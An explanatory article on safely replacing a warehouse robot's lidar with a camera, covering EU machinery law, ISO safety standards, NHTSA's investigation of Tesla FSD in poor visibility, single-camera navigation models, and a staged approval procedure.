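In Europe, the law may require a new safety assessment after a sensor change. The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements for machines sold or put into service there. It replaces an older directive and applies from 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). There is no transitional period, according to Euronorm's *The new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The Regulation does not apply to means of transport by air, so aviation rules matter more for a delivery drone.

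The Regulation does not mention sensor swaps as such. It asks whether a change is a "substantial modification", which depends on four conditions:

1. Somebody changes the machine, physically or digitally, after it has entered service.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
3. The change creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
4. The machine then needs significant new protective measures.

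The preamble states the fourth condition in those general terms, but the binding definition is narrower. For a robot like this one, it requires new guards or protective devices that make it necessary to modify the existing safety control system. (The alternative concerns stability and mechanical strength.)

Replacing the lidar with a spare of the same model is ordinary maintenance and does not count as a substantial change. Replacing it with the camera meets the first and third conditions, since the robot can no longer detect obstacles beside it. It also meets the second unless the robot's manufacturer planned for such a camera. Whether it meets the fourth depends on what the lidar did. If the lidar triggered the protective stops, the robot needs a new protective scanner connected to its safety controls, and the swap is probably substantial. If a separate scanner already triggers the stops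 and stays in place, the swap may not be substantial, even though the policy now works from different observations. A retrained policy or a new converter is a digital change and has to be checked against the same four conditions.

Whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties for the part of the machine that the modification affects. They have to carry out a new conformity assessment, write the technical documentation and keep it for ten years. A company that only wants to replace a discontinued camera may find it cheaper to ask the robot's manufacturer to approve the new one. The manufacturer can prepare for such requests, because its original risk assessment should cover any software updates it foresees. It could list the sensors it expects to support and the tests each one has to pass.

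The EU has not finished its rules for learned components in machines. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that took effect in July 2026, moves the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. According to EUROGIP, the detailed rules are due by 2 August 2028, and harmonised standards for AI in machinery, which manufacturers could use to demonstrate compliance, are not yet available. The general safety requirements apply in the meantime.

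These rules may also not cover the navigation policy. The amendment in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* covers AI that is high-risk because it serves as a safety component. A network that detects people and triggers a stop would clearly qualify, but a policy that only chooses the route while a separate scanner protects people might not. The Machinery Regulation also has requirements for control systems with "self-evolving behaviour or logic", a phrase the consultancy IBF Solutions quotes from the regulation's annex. It is debatable whether this includes a policy whose weights stay fixed after training.

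### What the ISO standards leave open

Substantial modification is a legal category. The ISO standards have no equivalent for deciding whether a sensor swap needs a new legal assessment, but they set out what a robot must be able to do after the swap.

| Text | Main subject | After a sensor swap | Learned policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | machines in the EU | new assessment if all four conditions hold | detailed rules for AI safety components due by August 2028 |
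| ISO 3691-4 | driverless industrial trucks | a new sensor for detecting people has to meet the requirements for that function | no specific test |
| ISO 13482 (2014 edition) | personal care robots | the risk assessment has to cover the new sensor | lists wrong autonomous decisions as a hazard, without a specific test for networks |
| ISO 21448 | road vehicles | the analysis has to cover the new sensor's weaknesses | guidance on machine learning, but no pass mark |

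ISO 3691-4 requires the system that detects people to meet performance level d, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours, averaged over the equipment's life. No realistic driving test could show that a learned policy is this reliable. By the rule used earlier for collision-free runs, one robot would have to drive for about 3 million hours without a failure, which is more than 340 years of continuous driving. Manufacturers of protective scanners instead reach this level with duplicated circuits, self-tests and known failure rates for each part. The engineer should therefore rely on such a scanner to protect people and treat the policy as an unproven component that the scanner can override.

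But a performance level describes faults in the equipment, and a scanner with no faults still can't detect somebody below its scan plane. ISO 21448 covers this kind of hazard, which arises while everything works as designed. Engineers following it look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or a reflective floor, and then change the design or restrict where and how the vehicle operates. The standard is written for road vehicles, but a warehouse engineer can use the same method. The triggering conditions for the new camera would include an obstacle within 0.45 m, a blank wall, and a person approaching from the side.

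### Tesla's driving software in poor visibility

The best-documented sensor change on machines around people is Tesla's. Its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software steers, brakes and follows routes under a driver's supervision. In mid-2021, Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It also introduced a degradation detection system, a runtime monitor meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver.

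The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating this monitor in October 2024 after four reported crashes. Its summary closing the first stage, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), counts nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the monitor did not detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more such crashes, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

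A last-moment warning is of little use because a driver at 25 m/s who takes 1.5 s to react and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 5 s and 82 m to stop.

Tesla started work on an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, the next, more serious stage, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles. It also added six recent incidents to examine. NHTSA has raised concerns about a possible defect but has not concluded that there is one.

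The questions in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, would be just as useful for a robot:

- How far away can the system detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare?
- How long does it take to recognise poor visibility, to warn the driver, and to hand over control?
- How often does the monitor detect real problems, miss them, and raise false alarms?
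- Did changes that reduced unnecessary braking also make the system miss more real hazards?
- How did performance in poor visibility compare before and after the move to cameras alone?

In the letter, NHTSA also asks about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", and about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Softening the alert makes false alarms less annoying but real warnings easier to overlook. NHTSA thinks that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the system was working poorly or that they had to step in. It asks Tesla to account for public claims that could have encouraged this, including a post by its chief executive, Elon Musk, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions".

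Tesla's 24 answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, including those about "Radar Saves Us", the individual crashes and the changes that reduced false braking. The inquiry still appears to be open, with no recall so far.

To separate a sensor's limits from a failure to transfer, an engineer can ask how a policy trained on the new sensor from the start would have done. If it would have failed too, the sensor is the problem; otherwise, the old policy did not transfer. NHTSA describes a transition to a camera-based perception system, not old software left running with the radar disconnected. The crashes are therefore evidence about what cameras miss in glare and dust, and about a monitor that reacted too late. They provide little evidence about moving an unchanged policy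 to a new sensor, as in the warehouse.

### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

One argument for using only cameras is cost. Most other companies developing self-driving cars add lidar, which Newsday describes as more expensive and Musk has dismissed as unnecessary. Another is that the software never has to choose between conflicting readings from different kinds of sensors. Tesla says a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the loss of performance in glare, and it presents FSD as far safer than a human driver.

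The opposing argument is that eight cameras facing the same low sun or dust cloud can fail together. A radar uses radio waves, so it can measure distance without visible light. A lidar would help with glare and darkness but less with fog, which also weakens its echoes. The choice of second sensor therefore depends on which conditions cause the cameras to fail.

Neither side has shown crash rates per mile in the same visibility with and without the extra sensor, which would settle the matter. Calculating a rate from the nine crashes requires mileage, and NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode. But NHTSA warns that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. A letter from the Office of Senator Markey (2026), citing a Reuters investigation, calls the data analysis behind Tesla's safety claims weak and misleading.

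On present evidence, the argument for a second kind of sensor is stronger when the task is to protect people. The nine crashes happened in conditions known to impair cameras, and Tesla's own analysis suggests that a better monitor would not have changed most of them. The argument is stronger still for a warehouse robot because it can stop safely almost anywhere, so the main consequence of a disagreement between two sensors is a late delivery.

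### Single-camera navigation and contact

Robot navigation is nevertheless moving towards single cameras. Mistral AI's *Robostral Navigate* presents an 8-billion-parameter model that follows written instructions using one ordinary colour camera. Mistral trained it entirely in simulation, on about 400,000 routes through 6,000 scenes. It succeeded in 76.6% of runs in unfamiliar buildings in R2R-CE, a standard simulated test of following instructions. The best earlier single-camera system scored 9.7 percentage points lower, and the best system with depth sensors or several cameras scored 4.5 points lower.

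The model usually picks a pixel in the current image as its next destination, along with the direction the robot should face on arrival. If the destination is out of view, it gives a movement in metres instead. Mistral AI says that picking a pixel makes the model robust to differences in camera lenses, which is plausible because the model doesn't have to convert the image into metres itself.

Something still has to turn the pixel into a place on the floor, and that depends on how the camera is mounted. On a flat floor, a camera at height H that sees a point at an angle θ below the horizontal is at a distance of

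D = H / tan θ

from that point. With the camera at 0.5 m and an angle of 10 degrees, the destination is 2.8 m away. If the camera has tilted by 2 degrees and the software calculates with 8 degrees, it sends the robot to a point 3.6 m away. A model that tolerates different lenses can therefore still be sensitive to a bent bracket.

Mistral describes the robot moving through spaces full of people, but the four measures it lists do not include contact. They are the success rate, the share of runs that came close enough to the goal at any point, a success rate that penalises detours, and the final distance from the goal. A robot could brush against a person and still do well on all four. If contact were as common in Robostral's successful runs as Pham and colleagues found on a similar task, only about 33% to 47% of its runs would have succeeded without touching anything. The true figure may be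 much better, but anyone who wants to use Robostral near people would have to measure it.

### A staged approval for the warehouse robot

The engineer should first make sure that the robot can go back to the old lidar. That lidar is discontinued, so the company needs working spares before the trial starts. Going back also means restoring the old converter, policy weights, alarm thresholds and safety settings together with the lidar, because a mixture of old and new parts is another untested system. Without spares, the robot has to stay parked whenever the procedure calls for the old sensor.

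The numbers in the procedure below are examples that a company would adapt to its own risks.

| Stage | Evidence required | Who may stop it | What forces a return to the old sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Review on paper | list of everything the lidar did; risk assessment; written decision on substantial modification | safety manager, robot's manufacturer | the camera would replace a protective scanner without being approved for that job |
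| 2. Parked robot | checks of the policy's input; both test cylinders and dark fabric at several distances and angles; replay of recorded drives | engineer, safety manager | a test object within stopping distance reads as free floor, and no other sensor covers it |
| 3. Closed floor | paired runs with dummies, some of them moving; tests of the safety layer and monitors | test operator, safety manager | contact with a dummy, or a safety layer that fails to stop the robot |
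| 4. Supervised shifts | four weeks at reduced speed among trained workers, with every stop and near miss on record | anyone on the floor | contact with a person, or twice the usual number of protective stops in a week |
| 5. Normal work | monthly cylinder test; incident log; start-up check of sensor model and software version | anyone on the floor | contact with a person, a failed cylinder test, or an unapproved change |

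**Stage 1** determines whether the swap can go ahead as planned. If the lidar also triggered the protective stops, the company has to fit an approved protective scanner first, because an ordinary depth camera can't take over that function, however well the policy drives with it.

**Stage 2** will probably reveal faults in the converter. The engineer can correct them and repeat the stage while the robot works with its old lidar. The dark fabric should come from the clothes people wear on the site, including winter jackets.

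**Stage 3** needs dummies of an adult, a person lying down, and a child if children can enter the building. A rail or rope can pull a dummy out from behind a rack. The operator should also cover the camera while the robot is driving and measure how long the alarm and the stop each take, as NHTSA asks Tesla to do for poor visibility. Even 300 varied runs without contact are consistent with a collision rate of about 1%, so passing this stage justifies only supervised work with the protective scanner switched on.

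**Stage 4** tests how people behave as well as how the robot does. If the robot averaged 10 protective stops a week with the old sensor, chance alone would produce 20 or more in fewer than 1 week in 250, so a week with 20 is a good reason to go back and investigate. A sharp drop also needs an explanation, because the policy may be keeping a better distance or somebody may have changed the scanner's settings. A quick test with the cylinders will show which.

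Anyone may stop the robot, but only the safety manager should be able to restart the trial. A shift supervisor who is behind on deliveries has too strong a reason to call a near miss harmless.

**Stage 5** approval covers one combination of camera model, mounting, converter, policy and site. If a technician fits a different camera, the start-up check should keep the robot parked until the new combination has gone through the stages again from stage 1. A software update or new policy should also go back to stage 1, although reviewers may find that some of the earlier tests still apply.
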